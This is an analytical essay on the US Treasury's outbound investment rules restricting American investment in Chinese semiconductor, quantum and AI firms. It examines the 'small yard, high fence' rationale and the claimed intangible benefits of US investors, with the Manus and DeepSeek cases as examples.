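# Why the United States restricted investment in Chinese AI and chips: the "small yard, high fence" and "intangible benefits" arguments

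## The program and the threat it was meant to address

The Outbound Investment Security Program is a set of US Treasury rules that bars American investors from putting money into certain Chinese technology companies and requires them to report some other investments in China. It covers semiconductors (computer chips and the tools for making them), quantum technology and artificial intelligence. The rules apply to "US persons", a legal term for American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States.

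Outbound investment is investment by US persons in companies abroad. The United States has generally favored open investment, both inbound and outbound, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), so the Biden administration had to justify restricting it. Officials argued that US investors bring know-how and contacts that China cannot replace with its own money, and that the government could confine the restrictions to a few militarily important technologies while leaving the rest of the economic relationship alone.

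### What the rules do

The program covers only some kinds of investment in Chinese companies: buying a stake in a private firm, setting up a joint venture, building a new operation from scratch (a "greenfield" investment), and lending on terms that let the lender convert the debt into ownership. Venture capital is the typical case. A venture capital fund raises money from institutions and wealthy individuals and buys stakes in young private companies. Its managers then usually advise the founders and introduce them to customers, recruits and other investors. A passive investor, who buys a Chinese company's shares on a stock exchange or holds them through an index fund, gets a claim on the profits but no part in running the business. Officials intended from the start to exclude most passive investment.

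The program divides the deals it covers into two tiers. Prohibited transactions, which US persons may not make, are investments in technologies that pose what the order creating the program calls a "particularly acute" threat. Notifiable transactions involve technologies that "may contribute" to the threat. Investors may make these deals but must report them to the Treasury. The plan that the Treasury floated in August 2023, for instance, would ban investments in Chinese designers of advanced chips but require only a report for investments in designers of less advanced chips. The reports are also meant to show the government how much American money goes into these fields and in what form.

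Investors must determine for themselves whether a deal is banned, reportable or neither, because officials do not approve or reject deals individually. They must first make what the rules call a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" into the Chinese company. Several commenters told the Treasury that such inquiries are hard to carry out in China and asked for a guarantee that investors who followed set steps would not be penalized. The final rules, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), contain no such guarantee, only a promise to consider all the circumstances. If an investor makes a prohibited deal, the Treasury can impose fines, force a sale of the stake and refer criminal cases to the Attorney General.

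The program took about seventeen months to set up. On 9 August 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), which required the Treasury to write the rules. The same day, the Treasury issued an advance notice, which sets out an agency's early thinking and asks for comment before it drafts anything binding. The Treasury received sixty letters in response. It published a full draft in June 2024 and received more than forty further letters. It published the final rule on 15 November 2024, and the rule took effect on 2 January 2025. The order refers to "countries of concern", but its annex names only the People's Republic of China, together with Hong Kong and Macau.

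### The finding of threat

Biden acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate private transactions after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. That condition probably explains why an order restricting American investment names China's own progress in sensitive technology as the threat, and treats the investment only as something that risks making it worse. The Chinese military is much easier to describe as a foreign threat than an American venture fund is.

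With the legal language taken out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. China's government is removing the barriers between its civilian and military industries, so what a commercial company develops can end up with the armed forces or the security services.
2. Progress in chips, quantum technology and AI makes it easier to build advanced weapons, break codes and conduct surveillance.
3. Certain US investments speed up that progress.
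4. So certain US investments risk worsening a threat to the United States.

The argument depends heavily on its first step because many companies in these fields sell to civilian customers. If Chinese industry kept its commercial and military sides apart, an American stake in a Shanghai chip designer would be an ordinary business matter. The order describes the barriers between the two sides as falling, partly through research and partly through the acquisition and diversion of foreign technology. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's advance notice, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), more concretely describes a government that directs companies to obtain particular technologies and seeks to compel them to hand those technologies to its military and intelligence services. Taken alone, though, this first step would justify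 restrictions on almost any industry, since such a government could also commandeer batteries or vaccines.

The second step keeps the program small by picking out technologies with an unusually direct military use. In the order, Biden mentioned more sophisticated weapons and the breaking of cryptographic codes. In its notice, the Treasury added faster and more accurate military planning, better logistics and mass surveillance. These are all predictions, but most are not very controversial, and members of Congress disagreed mainly over whether the list of technologies was too short. Some wanted to add biotechnology and energy, according to the American Journal of International Law's *President Biden Issues Executive Order Restricting Outbound Investment in National Security Technologies* (2023).

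The third step singles out American investors. Biden found that countries of concern "are exploiting or have the ability to exploit" certain US investments, including the help and prestige that come with the money. This would be true even if China had the ability to exploit such investments but had never done so. The order also states that some investments "may" speed up the development of sensitive technology. One official was less guarded in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing Executive Order* (2023), and told reporters that China "has exploited" US investments to build up its military and intelligence capabilities. The official did not name a company or deal.

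Biden's order cites no evidence for any of these steps. This matters less for the first two, because the Treasury described China's wish to serve military and commercial aims together as explicit policy, and the military value of fast computing is hardly in doubt. The third step is the claim that particular American investments made particular Chinese technologies arrive sooner or work better, which readers cannot check from the order. Officials may have had intelligence that they could not publish, and executive orders do not normally cite their sources.

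One commenter later objected that the Treasury's draft rule rested on misconceptions and unsupported assumptions about China's government and businesses. In the final rule, the Treasury replied that it was acting on the President's finding, which it quoted. This is an adequate legal answer, since the Treasury was carrying out an order and had no mandate to reargue it, but it gives the commenter no evidence. Members of Congress offered figures, including an estimate that Americans had more than $200 billion invested in Chinese firms with military ties. *A New National Security Instrument* (2023), from the Washington research institute CSIS, reported that estimate but said the available data made it nearly impossible to confirm.

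### The gap between export controls and inbound screening

Officials could point to a real gap in the law, whatever the strength of the evidence. The United States already had two main tools for keeping sensitive technology from China. Export controls, run by the Commerce Department, restrict the goods, software and technology that leave the country. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency committee, reviews certain foreign investments in American businesses, mostly mergers and acquisitions.

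Suppose a California fund buys a fifth of a Shanghai start-up that designs AI chips. The fund's partners help it hire a chief engineer, find customers and raise its next round of money. The export rules do not apply as long as the partners pass on no controlled technical information, and CFIUS has no foreign purchase in America to review. If the start-up succeeds, China gets a domestic source for a kind of chip that American companies may be forbidden to sell it. In the fact sheet it released with the order, *President Biden Issues Executive Order Addressing United States Investments* (2023), the U.S. Department of the Treasury argued that American investment undermines export controls when it helps China make controlled technology at home.

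Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease (2022), in the Atlantic Council's *Sand in the Silicon*, had made much the same case a year earlier with the example of a chip factory. Export controls can stop a particular machine or design from reaching the factory. But making good chips in large numbers also takes experienced managers, and export law cannot regulate management skill that arrives with an investment. They also pointed to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign firms to which Americans generally may not send US goods or technology. The list does not apply to capital, so adding the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei to it did not in itself stop anyone from investing in Huawei.

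Earlier presidential orders had already closed part of the gap by barring Americans from trading the public securities of Chinese companies that the government had listed for their work in defense or surveillance technology. But Washington had no comparable tool for private deals, in which investors do much more to help a company than they do by buying its shares on an exchange.

Congress had considered restricting outbound investment in 2018, when it strengthened CFIUS and lawmakers worried that joint ventures in China were passing on American technology. Some wanted the new law to cover outbound investment, but business groups objected, and Congress weakened or removed those provisions and tightened export controls instead, according to the Congressional Research Service. That compromise was sensible if the main danger was the transfer of identifiable technology. It did much less about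 funds that supply contacts and management advice, which had become officials' concern by 2023.

### From supply chains to Chinese technology

The bill that revived the subject addressed a different problem, American businesses moving important production to countries of concern. Senator Bob Casey, a Democrat, and Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, introduced the *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2021* with four co-sponsors in May 2021, during the pandemic. Its list of "national critical capabilities" began with medicines, medical supplies and protective equipment. It also included goods for repairing infrastructure after a disaster, parts for weapons systems, and the supply chains behind all of these. Businesses would have had to report such moves to a new committee under the US Trade Representative for review.

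Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease thought outbound investment controls were poorly suited to securing supply chains. Much of the American supply chain was already abroad, and barring companies from moving factories to China would not make those factories profitable in the United States. They recommended subsidies and other industrial policy for supply chains, and investment controls for China's development of its own technology, which they expected the controls to slow at best. Supporters had hoped to attach outbound investment provisions to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the semiconductor subsidy law, but Congress dropped them. When Biden issued his order a year later, securing supply chains was no longer among its aims.

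Casey and Cornyn meanwhile returned with a milder bill, the Outbound Investment Transparency Act, which would have required investors to report their deals but would not have banned any. On 25 July 2023, two weeks before the order, the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add it to the annual defense bill. It was broader than the order in some respects, since it covered hypersonic weapons and satellite communications as well as chips and AI, and Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. Casey told the Senate that the country needed the reports to learn how much critical technology it was transferring, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate mostly unified on China provisions despite NDAA fights*. Thom Tillis, a co-sponsor of the 2021 bill, was one of the six who voted against it.

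On the White House call, officials cited the 91 votes as proof that their approach had support from both parties. The vote shows wide agreement that American investment in Chinese technology should be monitored, but it is weaker evidence of support for prohibitions, which the amendment left out. A reporter on the call made the same point. The House version of the defense bill had no equivalent measure, and Congress did not write an outbound investment program into law until December 2025.

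Biden therefore went further than the Senate had, and in a different sequence from the one Casey described. Under the executive order, the bans and the reports would begin together, so the government chose which investments to forbid before it had the information the reports were supposed to provide. But Biden told the Treasury to consider, within a year of the rules taking effect, whether to add technologies to the list or remove some.

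## Sullivan's speeches and the promise of narrow restrictions

Biden's officials talked about restricting outbound investment for almost a year before he signed the order, and they promised to keep the restrictions narrow. Jake Sullivan, his national security advisor, set out the policy in three speeches between September 2022 and April 2023. He said only a sentence or two about investment in each speech, and most of what he said about restrictions concerned export controls. But he treated both as parts of one policy, which he came to call "small yard, high fence," meaning that the government would protect only a few technologies, but strictly.

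### The largest possible lead

Sullivan gave the first speech on 16 September 2022, at a conference on emerging technology, and the White House published his prepared text. American export policy had long aimed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors, an approach Sullivan called the "sliding scale". He said this was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

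A sliding scale releases older technology more or less automatically. Suppose American companies make the tenth generation of some chip and the government lets them sell China the eighth. When the eleventh generation comes out, the ninth can go on sale. Chinese buyers keep getting newer chips but stay two generations behind, and the restricted part of the market stays about the same size. A government that wants the largest possible lead has no such reason to release the ninth generation, and if it never does, its restrictions cover more of the market every year.

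The new goal also helps explain why Sullivan brought up investment. Under the old policy, it mattered little whether a Chinese company improved with American help, as long as it stayed two generations behind. If the aim is the widest possible gap, anything that speeds up Chinese companies is a problem, including money and advice that export rules don't cover. Sullivan did not make this connection explicitly, but he said the administration was working on an approach to outbound investments, particularly those that export controls would not cover and that "could enhance the technological capabilities of our competitors".

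Sullivan also wanted export controls to do more than prevent harm. He said the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and that such measures could wear down an adversary's forces over time. William Reinsch, a trade specialist, responded within days in CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* (2022). He thought Sullivan was abandoning a long-standing policy of "higher fences around a smaller number of items", and complained that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American technology companies that depend on export revenue. Within a month, Sullivan was describing his own policy in almost the same words.

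### Where "small yard, high fence" came from

Sullivan spoke at Georgetown University on 12 October 2022, when the administration released its National Security Strategy. The week before, it had restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips, the tools for making them and supercomputing technology. According to the White House (2022) text, Sullivan said that think tanks and universities had talked about a "small yard, high fence" for years and that "we are now implementing it."

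People usually credit the phrase "small yard, high fence" to Robert Gates, who was defense secretary under President Barack Obama. But in *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*, Gates (2010) called for a system in which "higher walls are placed around fewer, more critical items". A White House fact sheet from the same day set the goal of building "high walls around a smaller yard", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Export Control Policy as a Guide to Secrecy Reform*. Arms Control Today's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* called a third version, "higher fences around fewer items", the usual description of the reform. Gates may have used the exact phrase on another occasion, or later writers may have combined these versions.

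Gates wanted to shorten the list of controlled goods. The government was reviewing tens of thousands of license applications for exports to European Union and NATO countries and approving well over 95 percent. At the CIA in the 1980s, he recalled, officials had wasted time tracking technology that anyone could buy at Radio Shack, the electronics chain. He proposed a tiered list on which an item would drop to a lower level of control as it became less sensitive. This gave him a way to move items out of the yard. Sullivan used the slogan to defend new restrictions, and in his first speech he had just given up the sliding scale, which had served a similar purpose.

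The phrase entered the debate about China in October 2018, when the policy researchers Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks published an essay in Foreign Affairs, which the magazine Majalla reprinted as *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*. Laskai and Sacks credited Gates and defined the approach as being selective about which technologies to protect but aggressive in protecting them. They were criticizing the first Trump administration, which they believed wanted to separate the American and Chinese technology industries.

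Laskai and Sacks counted American investment in Chinese AI among the ties worth keeping. They noted that the American chip company Xilinx had bought DeePhi, a promising Beijing start-up, and that Google, Intel and Nvidia had bought or invested in others. They argued that American companies would need Chinese research and talent to keep up. So two of the people who brought "small yard, high fence" into the China debate saw a benefit in the kind of deal that Biden's program would later restrict. Much had changed in four years, and Sullivan did not have to agree with them, but their position shows that people can favor a small yard and still disagree completely about what belongs in it.

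Sacks saw this problem and offered tests. Sacks told a House committee in May 2019 that a technology should generally face greater control if it met three conditions:

1. It is essential to military technology, and not merely something that armed forces can use.
2. Few people understand it outside a small group of experts in the United States or like-minded countries.
3. The United States is truly ahead, and only countries with similar export controls develop the technology.

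These tests are useful because a technology can fail them. Much AI research would have failed at least the second because, as Sacks noted, companies often publish advanced AI systems openly online. She also wanted military and commercial experts to review the list regularly.

In his October speech, Sullivan offered a looser test. "Chokepoints for foundational technologies have to be inside that yard," he said. He did not define a chokepoint, but the term usually means a product or tool that an industry cannot do without and very few suppliers make, such as advanced chip-making machines. The test depends on American leverage as well as on how dangerous a technology is. That makes sense for exports, because withholding something China can buy elsewhere achieves little. It suits investment less well, unless the know-how that comes with American money counts as a chokepoint.

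### De-risking and the "technology blockade"

Sullivan gave the third speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 27 April 2023. Most of it was about rebuilding American industry. Near the end, he denied that US technology restrictions were a "technology blockade", Beijing's term for them. According to the White House transcript, he said they covered "a narrow slice of technology" and applied to a few countries that meant to challenge the United States militarily.

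He also narrowed his description of the investment measures. In both 2022 speeches he had talked about investments that could improve or speed up competitors' capabilities in the most sensitive areas. That wording could cover a deal that merely made a Chinese company a better competitor. Now he talked about sensitive technologies "with a core national security nexus", a phrase that requires some connection to security.

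Sullivan then borrowed a distinction from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and said that the United States was "for de-risking and diversifying, not decoupling". Decoupling means cutting economic ties broadly, while de-risking means reducing particular dangers in those ties and leaving the rest alone. One such danger is dependence on China for goods such as processed minerals, which diversifying suppliers can reduce. Another is that China will use American technology or help against the United States, and this is the only one of the two that investment restrictions address.

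De-risking and decoupling also differ in degree. A ban on American investment in advanced Chinese chip companies leaves most of the economic relationship untouched, so it counts as de-risking for the economy as a whole, but it is much closer to decoupling for an American fund that specializes in chips.

To show that the United States was not cutting off trade, Sullivan said that trade with China had set a record the previous year. The record is good evidence against broad decoupling, but it is a poor measure of the technology restrictions, because the administration introduced the chip controls only in October of that year and total trade includes many goods that nobody had proposed to restrict.

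Other officials made similar promises. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen spoke about economic policy toward China on 20 April, a week before Sullivan's speech. According to Sullivan, she said the United States could defend its security, compete with China in a healthy way and cooperate where possible, if China did its part. Paul Rosen, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, promised senators a "narrow and tailored" program on 31 May. On the August press call before Biden signed the order, an official called it a "national security action, not an economic one".

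Rosen's promise was about the size of the program, and the press-call promise was about its motive. Neither guarantees the other, since a government could restrict a single technology purely to protect its own companies, or many out of sincere fear for its security. The claim about motive is also harder to reconcile with what Sullivan had said. In September 2022 he called computing, biotechnology and clean energy sources of both prosperity and military strength, and said that preserving the American edge in science and technology was both a domestic issue and a national security issue. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the technologies in his small yard as those critical to "national and economic security". Officials could fairly say that security was the reason for the order, but saying that economics had nothing to do with it would have contradicted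 Sullivan's account of why these technologies mattered.

### Whether a maximal lead fits in a small yard

Seeking the largest possible lead can be compatible with keeping a small yard, because the lead determines how strict the restrictions are, while the size of the yard determines how many technologies they cover. A government could ban every sale and every investment in one technology and leave all the others alone. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead only in "certain technologies". He had also said that a few technologies would matter most, and guessed that 80 percent of American success would depend on 20 percent of technologies.

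In practice, though, strict restrictions tend to lead to more restrictions. To keep advanced chips out of China, the United States must also restrict the machines that make them. Then it has to consider restricting parts for the machines, the engineers who run them and the investors who pay for the factory. All of this serves one goal in one technology, so an official could honestly describe it as a single high fence, but a company that makes the parts would see a new restriction on its business. The investment program grew out of the export controls in this way.

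The choice of foundational technologies adds to the difficulty, because even a list of only three affects a large part of a modern economy. Sullivan said in September 2022 that computing hardware, algorithms and large datasets were producing discoveries "in virtually every scientific field". If so, holding back a country's computing also holds back its medicine and manufacturing.

The list of restricted technologies did start short. Sullivan had named three "families" of technology as especially important: computing, biotechnology and clean energy. The executive order of August 2023 drew only on computing, which he had divided into microelectronics, quantum information systems and AI. Reinsch had expected a much wider outbound order, guessing that it would follow Biden's September 2022 guidance for CFIUS, which also listed climate adaptation, critical materials and parts of agriculture. The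 order's narrower scope is the best early evidence that officials meant what they said about a small yard.

### Containment, decoupling and a growing yard

Besides objecting to the number of technologies restricted, Beijing accused the United States of containment, or trying to hold back China's rise. Sullivan's answer that the measures were narrow addresses the word "blockade" but only partly addresses the charge of containment, because a narrow restriction on the right technologies could hold a country back quite effectively.

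Former officials deny that this was the aim. For *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, Chivvis and Hsia (2026) interviewed thirty-three of them and concluded that the administration wanted to preserve American advantages while coexisting with China, having accepted that neither country could defeat the other without unacceptable losses. Chivvis and Hsia acknowledge that officials may describe their own work too favorably. They also report that the technology restrictions of 2022 made it harder to stabilize relations. Beijing was probably wrong about a general blockade but right about the technologies inside the yard, because a government that wants the largest possible lead in advanced chips also wants China's chip industry to advance slowly.

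Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, objected from the opposite direction and argued that decoupling was essential. If he is right, a small yard is inadequate because it preserves most of the economic relationship he wants to end. Sullivan replied to this general view when he returned to Brookings in October 2024. He said that going back to the Cold War pattern of almost no trade between rivals would be a mistake, and that the United States had to "meet somewhere in the middle". In *The Tech High Ground*, an essay in the May/June issue of Foreign Affairs, Sullivan (2026) added that American families had benefited from trade in farm goods and basic household products. That is a reasonable defense of trade in those goods, but it does little to justify trade in the large middle category of industrial goods, where Sullivan himself supported tariffs on Chinese electric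 vehicles.

Laskai and Sacks had made a different case against decoupling. American chip companies earn substantial profits in China and spend much of the money on research, so cutting off their sales there would weaken them. This is a serious argument against broad export bans but a weaker one against investment restrictions, since an American company can keep selling to Chinese customers without owning a share of a Chinese competitor.

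Reinsch's other worry was that the yard would grow. He predicted "enormous pressure" to add a catch-all provision that would make nearly every investment subject to review. A promise to stay narrow can resist such pressure only if it comes with some rule for leaving things out, and Sullivan came closest to giving one in October 2024. He said that officials asked at least four questions before they restricted a technology:

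1. Is it, or will it become, foundational to national security?
2. Does the United States have a clear advantage that competitors will work hard to close, or is it behind and open to coercion?
3. Can competitors quickly find a substitute, at home or in a third country?
4. How large a coalition of countries would support the control, and for how long?

The answers to the third and fourth questions could keep a technology out of the yard. If China can buy an equivalent from someone else, or if no ally will join in, American companies lose business and the restriction protects very little. But Sullivan did not say that a bad answer to either question would rule out a restriction, or how officials should weigh the four questions against each other. He said only that the yard was small and that "we're not looking to expand it needlessly", which left room for any expansion that officials considered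 necessary.

Sullivan also broadened his description of what belongs in the yard. In April 2023 he said that export controls would stay focused on technology that "could tilt the military balance". In October 2024, and again in his essay *The Tech High Ground*, he referred to the most sensitive technologies that will define "national security and strategic competition". The second description covers much more, especially since he wrote in the essay that the competition with China would run indefinitely across a wide variety of sectors.

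Sullivan still defended "small yard, high fence" in that essay as the best approach, and cited the restrictions on American investment in Chinese quantum computing as an example. He rejected the claim that export controls had backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry, because Chinese leaders had made that a top priority before the controls. The controls therefore did not start the effort, though they may have intensified it. On industrial policy, he called the choice of strategic industries a matter of judgment. He asked future administrations to explain those choices with specific criteria, but did not ask them to do the same for the technologies they restrict.

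## The argument that US investors bring more than money

Officials had promised a narrow program and planned to leave out most passive investment. On the August 2023 press call, a reporter asked why it would matter whether a company was private or public if the goal was to keep Americans from funding Chinese AI.

An official replied that "China doesn't need our money", according to the White House transcript. China invests more abroad than foreigners invest in China. "The thing they don't have is the know-how," the official said. American venture capital and private equity firms supply it by introducing founders to experts and connecting the companies they own to one another. People who buy shares on the Chinese stock market usually supply only cash.

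This answer rests partly on the idea that money is fungible, meaning that one investor's dollar can replace another's. Bauerle Danzman (2024), in *Statement for the Record before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, put the value of stock markets outside the United States at about $62.8 trillion. If Americans stopped buying Chinese shares, other buyers could easily take their place. She thought withdrawing all American money might be "symbolically satisfying" but would do little to slow China's military technology.

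That argument is convincing for large listed companies but less so for start-ups. A country can have plenty of savings and still have founders who cannot raise money, because banks and funds that finance apartment blocks may refuse a chip designer with no product. American money can therefore matter to a particular company even if China as a whole does not need it. Officials also did not stick strictly to the argument. Another official on the same call said the program would ensure that "U.S. capital" did not support the development of sensitive technologies abroad.

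### The five intangible benefits

Biden listed five "intangible benefits" in his order. He did not explain how they work, but each answers a common problem for a young AI or chip company:

1. *Enhanced standing and prominence.* A start-up with no sales cannot easily prove that its chip will work. When a famous fund buys a stake, engineers and customers who can't judge the technology themselves may trust the fund's judgment.
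2. *Managerial assistance.* Many founders are researchers who have never run a business. An experienced investor can help them decide when to hire a sales team or how to negotiate with the factory that will make their chips.
3. *Investment and talent networks.* A partner who has backed dozens of chip companies knows which engineers might change jobs and which other funds invest in the field.
4. *Market access.* An AI company needs a first big customer, and a chip company needs suppliers as well. The investor may already own part of a suitable one.
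5. *Enhanced access to additional financing.* Training AI models and producing chips cost far more than a first round of investment usually raises, and later investors are more willing to follow a backer they respect.

Only managerial assistance is know-how in the ordinary sense. The other benefits come from the investor's reputation and contacts. A ban cannot take back the skills Chinese managers have already learned from Americans, but a company may lose the benefit of an investor's reputation and contacts when the investor leaves.

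None of the five benefits strictly requires an investment. Bauerle Danzman warned that Americans who wanted to stay active in China might turn to lending, business consulting or university research partnerships. A consultant can give a founder much the same advice as a venture capitalist, but a consultant without shares has less reason to care whether the company succeeds.

This argument justifies restrictions only if US investors give Chinese companies something besides money that Chinese investors cannot provide, and if some of those companies matter to China's military or security services.

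### Do investors add anything besides cash?

Companies with prestigious investors do better on average, but this alone is weak evidence that the investors help them, because prestigious investors can choose the best companies. Two well-known American studies used methods that account for this.

David Hsu (2004), in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, compared competing offers that venture capital firms made to the same start-up at the same time. Founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a high-reputation firm, and these firms paid 10 to 14 percent less for shares in the start-ups. Since every firm was offering money, the founders were evidently giving up part of their company for something else. However, the study shows what founders thought a prestigious investor was worth, and they may have been wrong.

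Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016), in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, measured results instead, using new airline routes that shortened the trip between a venture firm and a company it already owned part of. The investor had chosen the company before the route existed, so the new flight could not have affected that choice and only made visits easier. Afterwards the companies produced about 3 percent more patents, and other patents cited theirs about 6 percent more often. Their chance of a successful sale or stock market listing also rose by a little over one percentage point. These effects are small, but they came from adding a few visits, whereas a ban removes the investor altogether.

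Investors do seem to add value, at least in the United States. The airline study also complicates the American case. If investors help more when they can visit, a partner in California should be of limited use to a founder in Shanghai. The big American firms dealt with this by opening Chinese offices and hiring local partners, but those partners could later do the same work for a Chinese fund.

### Could Chinese investors replace them?

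Officials offered no evidence on the call that Chinese investors lacked the skills of American ones. Kilcrease (2024), in *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy*, supported the claim with the chip factory example that she and Bauerle Danzman had used in 2022. She argued that few companies in the world can run a chip factory well and that American firms excel at it. That is a good reason to worry about an American chipmaker setting up a joint venture in China, but a weaker reason to worry about a financial investor that has never run a factory.

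In *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Weinstein and Luong (2023) counted 401 deals with American participants between 2015 and 2021, about 17 percent of all investment deals in Chinese AI companies. Those deals brought in about $40 billion, or 37 percent of the money invested. That sum includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same deals, so it greatly overstates the American contribution. But the deals' larger share of the money suggests that Americans tended to join bigger deals.

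However, Bauerle Danzman found that the United States supplied more than half of all foreign investment in China, and an even larger share in the sensitive technologies. If foreign investors in general bring something that Chinese investors lack, an American ban removes most of it.

Her figures also show how small the flows were. American investment in China, excluding newly built operations, fell every year after 2021, and in 2023 it was 30 percent of its 2021 value. In the technologies covered by the order, nearly all of it was venture capital and nearly all went to semiconductors. The rest, including AI, came to about $700 million in 2020. The data come from PitchBook, which collects reports of deals from filings, news articles and press releases, so they miss unannounced deals. The dollar totals are also a poor measure of the know-how involved, since a fund can give excellent advice along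 with a small investment.

Most of this decline came before the Treasury wrote any rules. An official said on the press call that venture firms and their limited partners, the institutions that put money into a fund without managing it, were already responding to the administration's warnings. Bauerle Danzman thought American policy was probably one cause and Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies another. Investors from other countries were pulling back too. Total foreign investment in newly built operations in China fell from roughly $120 billion in 2018 to under $20 billion in 2022.

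Research on Chinese start-ups gives little support to the officials' argument. *Foreign VCs and Venture Success* (Humphery-Jenner and Suchard, 2013) found that having a foreign venture investor did not in itself make a Chinese company more likely to reach a successful sale or listing. Foreign investors did better under some conditions, such as when they worked with a partner. The study covers many industries and an earlier period, and a sale or listing is a poor measure of technical progress. Still, if there was a large foreign advantage, this comparison should have shown it.

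The split of Sequoia Capital's Chinese business also suggests that investing skill can move to a new firm. Sequoia, one of the best-known American venture firms, announced in June 2023 that its Chinese arm would become independent. The new firm, HSG, kept its local partners and their contacts and continues to back Chinese AI companies. Chinese founders lost the Sequoia name but could still get advice from the same people.

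American investors probably still offer better access to American customers and engineers, and to buyers such as the big technology companies. Those connections are much more useful to a Chinese company that sells software worldwide than to one that makes chips for the Chinese army, which is the kind of company officials should worry about most.

### Did the help reach militarily important companies?

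*The CCP's Investors*, a February 2024 report by the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that five American venture firms had put at least $3 billion into Chinese companies in critical technologies, including some that supported China's military or state surveillance. One of the companies was SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which the American firm Walden International had backed in its early years. Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, sat on SMIC's board until 2018, which put an American investor in a position to give managerial help to a company that Washington now treats as a security problem.

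Unlike the order, the report shows that such investments happened. But the committee selected firms that were unusually active in China, so its examples can't show how common these deals were. They also can't show whether SMIC or the others would have developed more slowly with different investors.

Treasury officials were mainly concerned about companies whose importance nobody could yet see. In the podcast interview *The New Outbound Investment Regime with Assistant Treasury Secretary Paul Rosen* (Anderson, Van Grack and colleagues, 2024), the hosts asked Rosen whether the government knew of investments that its existing powers could not reach. Rosen described scenarios but did not name a company. In one, sophisticated American investors funded the next generation of chips or quantum computers in a country that might use them against the United States. He said the program deliberately covered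 early-stage companies that the government had not yet been able to identify and put on a list.

The focus on early-stage companies makes sense because investors help them most, but it also makes the claim that US investment helps China's military very hard to test. Most start-ups fail, and when a fund invests, neither it nor the Treasury can know whether a young AI company will end up supplying the armed forces or running a travel-booking service.

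### Benchmark and Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that browses the web, writes reports and does other tasks with little supervision. Its Chinese parent company, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The company released Manus in March 2025, and that spring the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company.

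When a prestigious American venture firm invested in Manus, a young Chinese AI company, it was just the kind of deal that officials had described. After the investment, Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and reincorporated its parent in Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes this as a way around the American restrictions. The Treasury looked into the investment but struggled to justify its review after the move, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*.

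Benchmark's backing presumably raised Manus's standing with American customers and buyers, though it is less clear how much Manus needed the help. Demand was so strong after the launch that people were reportedly reselling invitation codes for huge sums, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). By December 2025 Manus was earning $100 million a year in recurring revenue, and Meta bought it for more than $2 billion.

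Up to this point, most of the know-how had gone the opposite way from the one officials feared, since a Chinese team had left China and its technology belonged to an American company. Beijing evidently saw this as a loss. China's commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026, and on 27 April the country's main economic planning agency ordered Meta to undo it. In June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind the product down, while the founders sought $1 billion toward a buyback (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Manus announced in August that it would operate independently again.

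In October 2026 Manus's parent company raised more than $500 million, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, two investment firms with strong ties to China, led the round, and earlier investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part. The article does not mention Benchmark. By then Manus was reportedly earning at a rate of about $500 million a year, five times as much as when Meta bought it, and considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing. Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, gives a valuation about double what Meta paid.

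So whatever Manus gained from Benchmark and Meta may end up in China, though that required an order from Beijing. The October round is also evidence that Chinese investors can replace American ones, at least for a company that has already succeeded. We can learn very little about military risk from Manus, because its known products are general office and consumer tools.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, had taken no venture capital when its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. According to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), it took no outside money for its first three years, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for research and computing through his hedge fund, High-Flyer.

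DeepSeek began raising money in 2026 mainly because it was losing people. The technical report for its V4 model listed nearly 300 authors, and ten of them had left by the time the report came out in April. Larger companies were offering high pay, while DeepSeek's employees held stock options that had no market price. Selling shares to outsiders gave the options a price. DeepSeek was also planning its own data centers, which High-Flyer could hardly have afforded alone.

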